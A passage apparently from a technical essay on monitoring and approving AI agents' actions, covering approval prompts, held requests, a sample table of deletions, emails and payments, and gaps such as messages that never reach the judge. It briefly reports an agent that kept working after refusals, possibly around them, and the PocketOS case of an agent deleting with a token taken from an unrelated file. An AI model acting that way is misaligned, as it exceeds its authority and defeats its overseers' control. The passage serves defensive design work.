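Trusted code has to supply these facts, because an agent that has confused the two volumes would describe this one as staging. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether and how an action can be reversed, with stronger warnings for irreversible actions. For an email, the approver needs the full text, the attachments and every recipient. For a payment, they need the amount and currency, the invoice, the source of the payee's account number and any recent payments to the same payee.

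The approval should apply to that exact request, and the proxy should ask again if the volume's label changes in the meantime. A refusal should cover more than the exact request. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from an agent. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether it had found a way around the refusals. If a person refuses a request to delete vol-93ab, the proxy should block every request to delete that volume for the rest of the task.

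Finally, the prompts have to be rare. The company in the running example wants approval for only three of the seven requests. If the gateway settles the other four by rule, the person sees only the requests worth reading.

### The sample requests

Suppose the user tells the agent to clean up staging, send a report and pay the bills. The table shows whether each request can wait while the agent continues, and what a person or model would need to judge it:

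| Request | Can the agent continue on a stand-in reply? | Information for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| List volumes | No, it needs the identifiers | The task |
| Delete the staging volume | Yes, until it checks the result | The task and the volume's label |
| Delete the production volume | Yes, until it checks the result | The task and the volume's label |
| Email a colleague | Yes, unless it needs an answer from Ana | The text and attachments |
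| Email an outsider | Yes, unless it needs an answer from Bob | The text, the attachments and who Bob is |
| Pay $20 | Yes, unless it needs a confirmation number | The bill and earlier payments |
| Pay $2,000 | Yes, unless it needs a confirmation number | The bill and earlier payments |

The judge can often tell the two deletions apart from the trace, because the host's reply to the earlier listing may include the labels. In the PocketOS case, a judge would have had strong grounds to refuse the deletion, since the task was in staging and the token came from an unrelated file. Like Railway's delayed deletions, a held deletion can confuse an agent that lists the volumes again, so the monitor should settle the deletion before letting the new listing through.

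Holding a payment can also cause a deadlock. If the ledger entry in the earlier example must include the payment's confirmation number, the agent can't write the entry until the payment has gone out, and the monitor won't send the payment until the agent writes the entry. The operator would have to drop the rule or let the judge decide on the payment alone.

Holding is most useful for the email to Bob, because nobody can recall it after delivery. Suppose the agent attaches a report, and ten minutes later opens a file that marks the report as confidential. A monitor that decided immediately might already have sent the email, but one that held it can show the judge both the attachment and the confidentiality marking. If the judge refuses, the mail service never receives the message. But if nothing relevant happens before the task ends, the judge has little more information than at the start,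 and a wrong decision to release the email still can't be undone.

Some harmful messages would never reach the judge, such as the email that gives Ana a false bank account for a supplier. Kairos requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, but doesn't require this of the text, because a summary of an email has to repeat what the email said. If Ana's address comes from a trusted company directory and the text contains nothing sensitive, Kairos releases the message at once.
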